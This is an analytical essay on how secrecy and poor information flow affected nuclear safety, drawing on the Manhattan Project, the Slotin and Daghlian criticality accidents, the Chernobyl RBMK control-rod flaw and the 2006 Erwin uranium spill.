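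Explaining the purpose of the calculations to the soldiers was not the only reason they worked nine times faster. Feynman had also just replaced a manager who had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone, and the group learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. But some of the improvements would have been difficult for people who didn't know what the cards represented. For example, the soldiers noticed that a mistake affected only nearby numbers at first, so they could recalculate a small batch of cards around it while the main batch kept running.

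In Groves's defense, a delay in one place holds up the whole project only if everything else is waiting for it. Los Alamos could not make a bomb before Oak Ridge or Hanford delivered the material, however well its scientists were informed. The worst technical setback also had little to do with compartmentalization. According to *The atomic bomb*, a Los Alamos group under the physicist Emilio Segrè reported in April 1944 that reactor-made plutonium contained a second isotope, plutonium-240. This isotope gave off so many stray neutrons that the laboratory had to abandon its simpler design for a plutonium bomb. The group needed reactor plutonium to discover this, and freer conversation would not have produced any sooner.

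Szilard was probably right that compartmentalization wasted time, but this evidence doesn't show that it delayed the bomb. Groves's claim that it made work more efficient is plausible for a worker who watches a dial and turns a knob, but much weaker for anyone whose job includes noticing that something is wrong.

### Uranium and water at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge's task was to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small piece of uranium, most neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. In a larger piece, a smaller share escapes. The critical mass is the amount at which each split nucleus causes, on average, exactly one more to split.

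If each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before, the number of neutrons is multiplied by *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. Below the critical mass, *k* is less than 1. If *k* is 1.01, a thousand generations multiply the neutrons about 21,000 times. In solid metal this takes around 10 microseconds, which is too fast for anyone to react.

A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 becomes critical at 46 kilograms, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). But roughly 0.8 kilograms can be enough when the uranium is dissolved in water and surrounded by more water, which reflects escaping neutrons. The hydrogen in water slows neutrons very effectively, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones. The resulting burst of radiation can kill anyone standing nearby, although the liquid heats up and expands,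 which prevents a nuclear explosion like a bomb's.

By Feynman's account, the Army concluded that an accident at the Oak Ridge plant was impossible because a bomb needed perhaps 20 kilograms of purified uranium and the plant would never contain that much at once. It had not accounted for the water in the plant's vats, which slowed neutrons and so reduced the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and most of their subordinates did not know what they were making. The physicists who understood slow neutrons were at Los Alamos and did not know how the plant stored its material.

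The two groups came into contact because of an unrelated problem. Oak Ridge kept getting its uranium measurements wrong, despite written instructions from Los Alamos, so Segrè insisted on going to see what its staff were doing. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but eventually let him go. At the plant he saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked if they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and were astonished when he asked whether it would explode. Army officers took the workers' alarm as proof that Segrè should never have told them anything.

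Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would accumulate. At Los Alamos, Robert Christy's group calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's did the same for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes in the next room, just behind a wall that neutrons might pass through.

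The remedies were fairly simple. Staff could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions, and space the boxes according to certain rules. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant these instructions without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman answered that people could not obey rules they did not understand. He added, in words Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel went to the window, thought for five minutes and agreed.

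Feynman's argument is good because rules cover only the situations their author has imagined. Someone told to keep boxes a certain distance apart may well move a few into the next room to make space, but if they know why the distance matters, they will first ask what is behind the wall. The security risk of explaining was also small. Physicists had published the basic fact about slow neutrons before the war, so a foreign physicist would have learned little from the principle, though the exact quantities would have been more useful.

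After the explanation, staff at Oak Ridge set up small groups to do their own calculations, and engineers began redesigning the plant. Feynman returned a few months later to check the plans for a new building. The engineers told him that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous accumulation. Too embarrassed to admit that he couldn't read the drawings, he pointed at a symbol and asked what would happen if that valve stuck, mostly to find out whether it was a valve. The engineers traced the pipes and found a fault in the design. They now understood the hazard well enough to design against it, but a question from someone outside the team still helped them find a fault they had missed.

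Feynman was a practised storyteller and gave this talk about thirty years later, so his account needs checking. The official history confirms that Los Alamos made safety calculations for two Oak Ridge plants, Y-12 and K-25. But it credits them to groups under the physicist Edward Teller, whom the Army made its consultant on the danger, and does not mention Feynman's visit. It does make Christy's work on the vats plausible, since it lists him as the main person who calculated the critical mass of the "Water Boiler", a small reactor that ran on uranium dissolved in water. *Searching for a response* (2019), a scholarly paper on Feynman's wartime work, also describes Oppenheimer sending him to Oak Ridge to prevent such an accident. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* dates the visit to 1944, though both sources may derive from his own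 stories. The calculations are well established and the visit very probably happened, but the exchange with the colonel rests on Feynman's memory.

Secrecy was only part of the reason for the danger. Engineers had to design the plants before anyone had enough enriched material to run the relevant experiments, as the criticality specialist Hugh Paxton points out in a history reprinted in Schlesser's Los Alamos training manual, *Nuclear Criticality Safety*. Full openness would have given Oak Ridge theoretical estimates and a warning, but no measurements.

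### Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass

At least three people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist whom Britain had sent to help, passed information on weapon design that the Department of Energy's history describes as detailed. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, passed data on implosion and other aspects of the design. Implosion, the hardest part of the project, means using explosives to squeeze plutonium to a critical state. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed sketches and descriptions of parts for the implosion bomb.

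Stricter compartmentalization would not have stopped Fuchs, because his job was to work out the theory of implosion. It might have kept him from learning about other parts of the programme, but he would still have had some of the most valuable material. Hall worked on implosion experiments and could have given away his own results under almost any rule. The rest of what he passed on more likely came from the laboratory's openness, which supports Groves's case for compartmentalization. The Soviets used Hall's information to confirm and supplement what Fuchs gave them, so if Hall had known less, they would have had less to check Fuchs's information against.

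Greenglass's case doesn't clearly support either side. As a machinist, he was among the people the colloquium compromise was supposed to exclude, so ending the colloquium would have made little difference to him. The shops made moulds for the explosive charges that produced the implosion, and a machinist could draw a mould without being told what it was for. But compartments did limit what he knew about the theory, and his sketches were much cruder than Fuchs's reports.

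Better vetting might have kept all three out. Clearance was slow in the early months, and in September 1943 the laboratory began to supplement it where necessary by having members vouch for each other's loyalty. Vouching offers little protection against a spy whose colleagues like him. Feynman was friendly enough with Fuchs to borrow his car, which Fuchs also used to carry secrets to Santa Fe.

Excluding the British would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but also some of the laboratory's most useful critics. In May 1944 the British physicist Geoffrey Taylor showed that a boundary between two materials becomes unstable when the lighter one pushes the heavier. The explosives might therefore not squeeze the plutonium evenly, and his warning helped to change the whole implosion programme. According to the official history, Los Alamos had plenty of nuclear physicists but few people with experience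 of how materials flow under pressure. A rule that admitted only people already known to be necessary might have kept Taylor out, because the laboratory did not fully appreciate the problem until he explained it.

Los Alamos was also careless with some simple precautions. Night patrols confiscated about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away. Feynman complained at meetings that the laboratory kept its bomb papers in wooden cabinets with ordinary padlocks, and showed that he could pull papers out from underneath. He also says he reported a hole in the outer fence by leaving through the gate and coming back through the hole until the sergeant noticed, and that the sergeant first tried to have him arrested.

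### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

The physicists who explained critical masses to Oak Ridge had a serious safety problem in their own work. To measure how close a piece of plutonium was to becoming critical, they surrounded it with material that reflected neutrons back into it, adding more until the reaction nearly sustained itself. They did much of this by hand. Hawkins and colleagues record that, by the end of the war, one accident during these experiments had exposed four people to a large amount of radiation and another had killed someone.

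*Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) describes how Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere on 21 August 1945 when the assembly became critical. He was working alone, apart from a security guard who did not see what happened. Daghlian then carefully took the stack apart and put the plutonium away, which made it impossible to reconstruct the accident reliably. He died of radiation sickness less than a month later. In response, management forbade anyone to do such experiments alone, but did not require a written plan or a second safety device.

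On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin had seven other people in or near the room, so he broke no rule against working alone. He was one of the most experienced people in the field, and according to Paxton he had advised the Oak Ridge team that came to Los Alamos that year to study how uranium might accumulate in its plant. A colleague, Alvin Graves, was about to take over some of the experiments and asked for a demonstration. Slotin at first said he lacked the right materials, then remembered that some plutonium cores had arrived that morning for another purpose. He offered to do the demonstration "in about two minutes", using two hollow half-shells of beryllium as the reflector.

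Malenfant reprints a report written a week later by Raemer Schreiber, another physicist in the room. Schreiber had joked that he would leave if Slotin meant to do the experiment in two minutes, but would stay if Slotin took half an hour. He was not seriously worried, because everyone trusted Slotin's judgement, and he went on with his own work about fifteen feet away. Two or three minutes later he saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. The upper shell, which most accounts say Slotin was holding up with a screwdriver, had slipped. Slotin threw it off at once, which stopped the reaction. Canada's History's *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"* reports that he apologised to Graves at the hospital and put his own chance of living at less than half. He died nine days after the accident.

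None of this came from ignorance or compartmentalization. Everyone doing the experiment knew what a critical mass was, and Slotin understood immediately what had happened to him. The laboratory had made knowledge its main safeguard, and its Health Group's only responsibility for these experiments was to make sure that the people doing them knew the danger. Hawkins and colleagues write that the experiments seemed so safe when they went well that the experimenters became overconfident.

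Schreiber and Malenfant judge Slotin differently. Schreiber thought him not guilty of criminal negligence, because the radiation monitors were running, he had provided wedges to stop the shell from dropping, and enough observers were present "who, by their silence, agreed to the procedure". Malenfant, writing fifty years later in the form of a modern incident report, criticises the experiment, which Slotin began on the spur of the moment in a cluttered room, without a plan or a proper record. He puts much of the blame on managers who had not introduced effective controls after the earlier accidents.

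Schreiber's remark about silence is the weakest part of his defence. Graves was there to learn, Schreiber was busy with something else, and nobody had the job of deciding whether the experiment should go ahead. The only new rule since Daghlian's death brought more people into the room but did not assign any of them to review the experiment, and the accident exposed all of them to radiation.

Malenfant recommends that someone with experience of similar work independently review every experiment, and that each experiment have at least two independent safety mechanisms. Oak Ridge's engineers had followed much the same principle when they tried to ensure that no single stuck valve could cause an accident. Malenfant wrote with hindsight, but the principle was already known in 1946. He also warns that no procedure can guarantee safety, and that an experienced and careful operator is still the most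 important protection.

After Slotin's accident, the laboratory's deputy director stopped all assembly by hand until Los Alamos had a building for doing such experiments by remote control. The new facility began operating in April 1947, with its operators in a control room a quarter of a mile from the plutonium and uranium.

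## Soviet RBMK reactors before Chernobyl

The operators of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine did not know that, under some conditions, an emergency shutdown would raise the reactor's power for several seconds before lowering it. Like the wartime workers at Oak Ridge, they had not learned something about their own equipment that specialists elsewhere in the same programme knew. The reactor's designers had described the effect in a letter to the plant's director more than two years before unit 4 exploded on 26 April 1986.

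The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the fullest account, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the agency's head. INSAG-7 reprints two Soviet reports from 1991. A commission led by N. A. Shteynberg wrote one for the state nuclear regulator. The other, which is less critical of the design, came from a working group that included directors of the institutes responsible for the reactor. Both Soviet groups agreed that the control rods had a dangerous flaw.

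### How a control rod could speed up the reaction

An RBMK is a type of Soviet reactor built around a huge stack of graphite bricks, which slow neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Water boils as it flows through channels in the stack, and the steam drives turbines, as the American Nuclear Society's *Chernobyl Through the Mist of Decades* explains. Because the graphite already slows the neutrons, the water's main effect is to hold back the reaction by absorbing some of them. If more of the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, the reaction speeds up, and the extra heat produces still more steam.

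Operators controlled the reaction in unit 4 with 211 rods, most of which entered from above. Each contained a material that absorbs neutrons strongly, so lowering a rod slowed the reaction. Water would normally have filled the channel below a raised rod and absorbed some neutrons too, so the designers hung a length of graphite, called a displacer, below the absorbing part of most rods. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so moving these rods had a bigger effect on the reaction.

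The graphite displacer was shorter than the core, the part of the reactor that holds the fuel, which was 7 metres high. When an operator raised a rod all the way, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came back down, its absorbing part entered at the top and slowed the reaction there, but the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom and sped up the reaction there. The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the water below it, and a rod took about 18 seconds to go in completely.

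The descending control rods usually slowed the reaction at the top of the core more than they sped it up at the bottom. But an RBMK is so large that its upper and lower halves can behave almost like separate reactors. They did on the night of the accident, because xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up between them. The rods could therefore slow the reaction in the upper half while it ran out of control in the lower half, and the steam made this worse.

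A rod that was already a metre or two into the core had no water left beneath its graphite, so lowering it further only slowed the reaction. When operators had raised nearly all the rods, few were in this position, and many would first push water out of the bottom of the core when lowered. Raising the rods also made the reactor more sensitive to steam. The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* describes the operating reactivity margin as essentially the number of "equivalent" rods still in the core. A partly lowered rod counts as a fraction, so a margin of 30 could mean about a hundred rods lowered by 1.4 metres each.

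Calculations made after the accident showed that with a margin of about 30, an emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly from the start. With a margin of 15, it had only a weak effect in the first six seconds, and with a margin of 7, it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

Chernobyl's instructions required a margin of 26 to 30 rods in normal operation at full power. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to go below 26, and had to shut the reactor down immediately if the margin fell to 15. Shteynberg's commission estimated that the margin was 8 rods about a minute before an operator pressed the emergency button, and the other Soviet group estimated 6 to 8. The operators probably didn't know it was this low. The control desk didn't display the margin, and the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres away, took 10 to 15 minutes, and had become unreliable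 during the test they were running. Engineers later calculated the figure at another plant from a magnetic tape.

The IAEA group thought the rods were probably decisive but could not be sure what had started the surge. Nuclear Engineering International reported another view, that slowing pumps and slightly warmer water had already caused boiling at the bottom of the core. The second Soviet group's three computer models also failed to reproduce the alarms recorded three seconds after the operator pressed the button. But the evidence for the flaw in the rods doesn't depend on these reconstructions, because engineers had measured its effect on real reactors before the accident.

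### The accident at Leningrad in 1975

The first warning was an accident on 30 November 1975 at Leningrad unit 1, the first RBMK, which destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactive material. The operators had been running the reactor with a reactivity margin well below 15 control rods. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel.

The Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery, which was responsible for the reactor's design, then set up its own commission. In May 1976 the commission recommended more work on what would happen if the amount of steam in the core rose sharply, and on whether the emergency system could cope. Its recommendations had little to do with manufacturing. The Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the reactor's physics, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but engineers installed one only after Chernobyl. Shteynberg's commission concluded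 that the 1976 commission's members had understood that the design was to blame.

People in the ministry and its institutes therefore knew, or strongly suspected, the real cause. According to Shteynberg's commission, nobody told those in charge of operating RBMKs, and the staff at Chernobyl did not learn what had happened or why. The false explanation may have done more harm than silence, because a manager who believed it would have inspected fuel channels for defects and seen no reason to worry about the margin.

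From 1976 the designers used richer fuel and added automatic controls to make the reactor steadier, but as the fuel aged, the reactor became about as sensitive to steam as before. In 1980 the institute that designed the reactor listed its hazards in a study of the Chernobyl plant. The institute noted that a smaller margin made the reactor more sensitive to steam, and that the reaction could become extremely uneven at low power.

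Little of this reached the operators' instructions. The instructions in force at Chernobyl in 1986 set the limit of 15 rods, but described the margin as a means of spreading power evenly through the core. They did not mention that the emergency system depended on the margin, or list it among the important quantities to control at all power levels. An operator could reasonably have thought that a low margin made the reactor awkward to run but not dangerous.

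### The measurements at Ignalina and the letters that followed

In November and December 1983, specialists starting up the first reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that moving control rods down from their highest position briefly increased the reaction. Tests during the start-up of Chernobyl's unit 4, the reactor that later exploded, showed the same thing. The designers already had some idea of the problem. In February 1977 they had proposed countering it by driving short rods in from below during an emergency, but most plants, including unit 4, never adopted the proposal.

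The Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter of 23 December 1983 that an emergency shutdown could add to the chain reaction after a reactor had dropped to half power. The institute expected a more thorough analysis to reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the control rods and studying how they would behave in accidents. Until then, it wanted the operating rules to limit how many rods an operator could raise completely. Shteynberg's commission thought these measures might have prevented the Chernobyl accident. The commission does not list the letter's recipients.

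The design institute sent out its own letter on 2 February 1984. In a translation published by Forgotten Chernobyl, a history website, the institute's deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov, reports that 24 emergency rods moving together had produced only a small effect, about 3% of the amount that would make a reactor's power run away almost instantly. He adds that nobody had seen an increase when all the rods dropped at once, because some were always partly lowered and masked the effect. He calls the effect "a known phenomenon" and writes that decisions had already been made.

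The letter went to officials in Moscow, the Kurchatov Institute and the directors of several plants, including Chernobyl. It asked the plants with reactors like unit 4 to leave no more than 150 rods fully raised and to keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. It also suggested several ways to redesign the rods. But a busy director could easily have concluded that the problem was minor and that the designers were dealing with it. The letter's reassurance depended on enough rods being partly lowered, and unit 4 had too few in that position on the night of the accident.

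The limit proposed in the letter was also too weak, because a plant could have followed it and still been in danger. If 150 of the 211 rods were fully raised and the other 61 were half a metre into the 7-metre core, the margin would be only about four rods. Shteynberg's commission similarly calculated that the proposal would have allowed a margin of 3 to 5 rods, far below the existing minimum of 15.

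Nobody added even this limit to the operating instructions, and the designers did not change the rods. In December 1984 a national council on nuclear power approved proposals to bring existing RBMKs partly into line with the safety rules, but its experts had overlooked some of the characteristics that later mattered most. The IAEA group found that many people had believed the dangerous conditions would never occur, and that the matter had apparently been forgotten. The operators still assumed that the emergency button would stop the reactor whatever its condition.

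### How INSAG-7 revised the 1986 account

In August 1986 Soviet scientists presented their explanation of the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. Their report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986), gave the prime cause as "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff. The IAEA's advisory group and the Soviet experts jointly wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, which largely accepted this explanation. Nuclear Engineering International observes that the emphasis on human error also suited Western nuclear professionals, who were trying to convince the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

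The Soviet delegation did not mention the flaw in the rods. Some foreign analysts found that steam alone could not easily explain the surge and suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts publicly acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

Within days of the accident, some Soviet specialists suspected that the reactor's design was at fault. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director, A. P. Aleksandrov, blaming the design of the core and a poor understanding of its physics. On 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. Although the institute supervised the reactor's physics, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings in June at which a scientific council blamed the accident entirely on staff mistakes.

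INSAG-7 withdrew several of the advisory group's earlier charges against the operators. The 1986 report had said the rules forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts of thermal power, but no such rule existed. The advisory group had relied on oral statements from Soviet experts. No rule forbade running all eight main pumps either, although some pumps exceeded their permitted flow. Plant procedures allowed the operators to disable one of the automatic shutdown signals, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system.

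The group still thought the operators had made serious mistakes. They let the margin fall below the limit, although they had not been told the main reason for the limit. When they could not raise the power to the level planned for the test, they went ahead at 200 megawatts instead of stopping to think. The group kept most of INSAG-1's other conclusions but put much more weight on the reactor's design, the lack of independent review and weak regulation.

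Anatoly Dyatlov (1995) argued in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* that this did not go far enough. He denied that a high flow of water had caused boiling at the bottom of the core. Dyatlov was hardly a neutral witness, since he had been the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test and a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison. But Shteynberg's commission supported him on the more important point that the reactor did not meet the safety rules in force when it was designed.

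### Classified information and information nobody passed on

Secrecy rules kept some information about the RBMK from people who needed it. Other information was not secret but still did not reach them, because nobody had the job of sending it, explaining it, or checking that they had acted on it. Declassifying documents does not solve this second problem.

Classification seems most important in the Leningrad case. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post, counts at least thirteen serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before Chernobyl and describes them as state secrets, kept even from the industry's own managers and operators. Digges writes in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant* that radio and television told people near the Leningrad plant to stay indoors in 1975, but that the details of the accident were still classified decades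 later. But neither source quotes a classification order, and the IAEA group blames poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants, which would have been a problem even without such an order.

The secrecy protected very little that a foreign government could have used. Only the Soviet Union built and ran RBMKs, so the staff of Soviet plants had the most to gain from knowing about a fault in the rods. The false explanation protected the reputations of the designers and the industry. It also kept the operators from learning that a low margin had preceded a serious accident.

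The Ignalina warning is different, because the design institute sent it to the plants. The institute still followed some habits of secrecy, such as identifying organisations by post-box number instead of name. INSAG-7's Russian reference list marks the Kurchatov Institute's earlier letter with the abbreviation for "for official use", a milder restriction than state secrecy. Such markings may have discouraged people from circulating the warnings. But the design institute's letter reached Chernobyl's director, and the failure after that was mainly one of safety discipline, because nobody made sure that the instructions were changed or that the operators understood the reason for the change.

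The designers' reluctance to admit a mistake probably played a large part too. Fifteen RBMKs were running in 1986, and even in 1990 they supplied almost half of Soviet nuclear electricity, so a public admission would have raised the question of whether to shut them down. Less than a month and a half after the accident, the designers announced that operators would keep almost all rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. They also doubled the minimum margin to 30 and added more neutron absorbers. That they produced these measures so quickly suggests they had lacked willingness more than knowledge. The industry later replaced the rods with a safer design.

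A strong regulator might have forced them to act earlier. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the nuclear safety regulations and get each one authorised. Shteynberg's commission found violations of nine articles of those regulations, but the design documents for unit 4 listed none, and the supervisory bodies approved the plant's safety report in 1975. Until 1984, the committee responsible for nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, so it was not in a good position to insist on anything, even if it had known about the violations. The commission worked for that committee's successor and had some reason to blame the designers, but it also criticised the regulators.

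### What openness would have changed

An honest report on Leningrad, even an unpublished one, would probably have done the most good. If every RBMK plant had learned from it how the reactor behaved with a low margin, the staff at Chernobyl would have had a concrete reason to respect the limit. They might still have ignored it, since they had already run the reactor with a margin below 15 rods for several hours the day before the explosion. But the limit would have been harder to break if they had known that it kept the emergency button from speeding up the reactor, and had not seen it as a rule about spreading power evenly.

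Publishing the details of the design would have let outsiders look for the flaw too. Foreign analysts' success in 1986 suggests that they could have found it, although by then they knew the reactor had exploded and had data from the moments before. Before the accident, they would have needed a reason to study that particular combination of raised rods, low power and uneven reaction. Even if they had warned the Soviet authorities, they could not have forced a change to the rods.

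Sharing the 1984 letter within the plant would have been useful. If the director had sent it to the control room with a plain explanation, an operator might have asked what would happen when hardly any rods were partly lowered. The letter didn't contain a good answer, so the plant would have had to ask the designers. The designers also needed information from the plant. Shteynberg's commission thought that the reactor's designers and the regulator should have had to approve the test at unit 4, although the main safety regulations didn't require it. No one reviewed the test with both the designers' knowledge of the rods and the plant's knowledge of what it was planning to do.

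## The 2006 uranium spill in Erwin, Tennessee

On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of dissolved high-enriched uranium leaked from pipes at a factory in Erwin, Tennessee, and could have started a chain reaction. The factory's owner, Nuclear Fuel Services, makes reactor fuel for the US Navy. Unlike the operators at Chernobyl, who had not been warned about their own reactor, the regulator in Erwin knew about the spill within two weeks and had work in the building stopped. But residents, outside critics and Congress did not hear about it for more than a year, because the regulator withheld most of its documents about the factory from the public.

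### How the uranium escaped

The spill happened in a building that prepared fuel for civilian power stations by mixing high-enriched uranium with natural uranium. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), described the accident in its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* (2007). Workers wanted to move an unused filter glovebox, a closed cabinet for handling hazardous material. They opened and drained its filters but did not reseal the system tightly. The next time uranium solution went through the transfer line, some of it leaked into the glovebox, ran out through the drains and spread across the floor.

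As at wartime Oak Ridge, the danger was that the solution might collect in a compact shape, from which fewer neutrons escape. The glovebox was big enough for this, and nothing prevented liquid from building up inside. The puddle on the floor was too shallow to be very dangerous, but it came within four feet of an elevator pit, according to a letter from members of Congress. Matthew Wald of the New York Times quoted the letter in an article that TMIA reposted as *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant*. The company said the elevator was only a dumbwaiter. The NRC nevertheless judged that a chain reaction had been possible in either the glovebox or the pit, and that it would probably have killed at least one worker or made them seriously ill.

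The NRC wrote that the total volume of the transfer would have been more than enough to cause a criticality accident "in different circumstances". It did not claim that the 35 litres alone would have been enough. Two congressmen later left out "in different circumstances" when they quoted the judgement, which made the accident sound slightly closer to happening than the NRC had said.

Workers had reported a yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times before the spill. Their supervisors assumed it was natural uranium left over from testing and did not investigate fully. An order reprinted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Publication of Confirmatory Order and Opportunity for Hearing* (2007) lists further failures: nobody told plant management about the liquid, the company's safety analysis had not considered that solution might get into the glovebox from the transfer line,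 and the company did not notify the commission within the required hour. Secrecy rules do not explain these failures or the supervisors' inadequate response to the workers' reports.

### The "Official Use Only" policy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC began to reconsider what it published about nuclear plants. In May 2004 the Office of Naval Reactors, which oversees the Navy's reactors within the Department of Energy, sent the NRC a classified letter about two factories that handled high-enriched uranium, one in Erwin and the other owned by BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia. That August the NRC adopted a policy of marking nearly everything about the naval work at both sites "Official Use Only", a label for unclassified information that the government does not want to publish.

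The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also removed 1,740 archived documents from its public records system, according to a letter by Joe Barton and Ed Whitfield, two senior Republicans on the House energy committee. The NRC filed the letter as *EDO Principal Correspondence Control* (2007).

The policy's main purpose was to make theft and attack harder. Klein (2007), the NRC's chairman, told Congress that high-enriched uranium was more attractive to thieves than the low-enriched uranium at most commercial fuel plants, and that Naval Reactors had given specific examples of how earlier publications could help an attacker. These examples were in the classified letter, so outsiders could not assess them. In *Update of Communication Plan for Withholding Information from the Public*, Pierson (2005) argued more generally to NRC staff that facts which seem harmless separately could help a terrorist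 "when viewed as a composite whole". Groves had similarly worried about spies combining published fragments.

Under this argument, it is hard to know where to stop withholding documents, because almost any of them could be the missing piece. Under Pierson's plan, inspection reports, meeting notices and emails about the two factories were all "Official Use Only" unless an exception applied. Staff also had a prepared answer for members of the public who already had copies of withheld documents, suggesting that they destroy the copies and not discuss them with anyone who lacked a "need to know".

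One exception to the policy covered the civilian fuel project to which the Erwin building belonged. Klein explained that the documents about the spill were still withheld because they described how the company handled high-enriched uranium inside the factory's high-security area, which raised the same concerns as the naval work. The policy paper was itself "Official Use Only", partly because it referred to the classified letter, so residents could not read the policy either.

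### Who knew about the spill

| Group | When it learned of the spill | How |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | By 18 March 2006, but later than the one-hour deadline | Its own dealings with the company |
| Mayor of Erwin | In the weeks after the spill | Conversations with the NRC inspector based at the plant |
| Tennessee's radiation office | By 9 June 2006 | The NRC's inspection report |
| Congress and the public | April 2007 | The NRC's annual report to Congress |

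The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote to the company about the shutdown on 18 March 2006, as its later letter, *Processing of Special Nuclear Material Currently in the BLEU Preparation Facility Systems* (2006), confirms. That May, the NRC's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2006) publicly stated that the building was in "safe-shutdown mode". The passage cites the March letter but does not mention a spill.

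The public found out because an older law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to tell Congress every year about events that matter for public health or safety. The NRC could not leave the spill out, but its staff initially tried to conceal where it had happened. The NRC's *Draft Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* gives the location as "withheld for security reasons" and misdates the spill to 4 May. A reader could hardly have connected that entry with the shutdown in Erwin. The public notice of 4 May 2007 gave the correct place and date.

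Barton and Whitfield complained that Congress had learned of the spill only from the annual report. They agreed that the NRC should withhold sensitive security information but objected that it had also withheld many documents with no security significance.

They also pointed out that secrecy had kept people from exercising a legal right. The NRC's February 2007 order on the spill and other violations had changed the company's licence, and anyone adversely affected had 20 days to request a hearing. That period ended on 13 March, before the public knew about the order or the spill. Klein acknowledged that the NRC had not explicitly considered hearing rights when it adopted the policy.

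### How the NRC changed its policy

In June 2007 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told their staff to re-examine the policy. In July the NRC released the order and a redacted transcript of a closed meeting with the company, as announced in *NRC Releases Documents Concerning NFS Uranium Spill* (2007). The agency published the whole order because the text identified no current security problems. It also gave the public a new 20-day period to request a hearing, and received six requests.

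On 31 August the commissioners overturned the policy. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC to Release Documents Regarding Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies* (2007), about 1,900 documents created since the start of 2004 were then unavailable to the public. Staff would remove sensitive details from the most important ones, including inspection reports and licensing decisions, and release them. They would treat new documents the same way. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007) adds that the withheld material included 45 licence amendments.

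The new policy was more open, but it did not require the release of documents from before 2004. Staff also had to read and redact each document, and they expected the existing ones to take until May 2008. The change seems to have lasted, since the WISE Uranium Project, a website that tracks the industry, links to an August 2023 NRC inspection report on the Erwin plant.

### Whether secrecy disabled oversight

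The NRC still oversaw the factory under the secrecy policy. It had an inspector at the site, sent a team to investigate the spill, and carried out three reviews before it let the building restart. The company removed the glovebox and filled the elevator pit with concrete. The state's radiation office also received the inspection report.

The policy weakened the checks on the NRC itself. This mattered because the NRC and the company both acknowledged, in mediation during 2006, that past enforcement had not stopped violations from recurring and that a poor safety culture seemed to be part of the reason. The NRC agreed not to cite the company for the violations, and the company agreed to have outsiders assess its safety culture twice. This may have been a sensible bargain, given that the usual penalties had failed. But nobody in Erwin could argue for stricter terms, and Congress could not ask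 why the NRC had accepted these.

Critics of the factory's security were also poorly informed. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in April 2005 that the NRC's security standards for the two factories were inadequate. Under Pierson's plan, staff would reply that the NRC had strengthened security but could not describe the measures in detail. The February 2007 order shows that the critics had some reason for concern. Two guards wilfully failed to search a vehicle in August 2005, and the factory failed to meet requirements in a mock attack two days after the spill.

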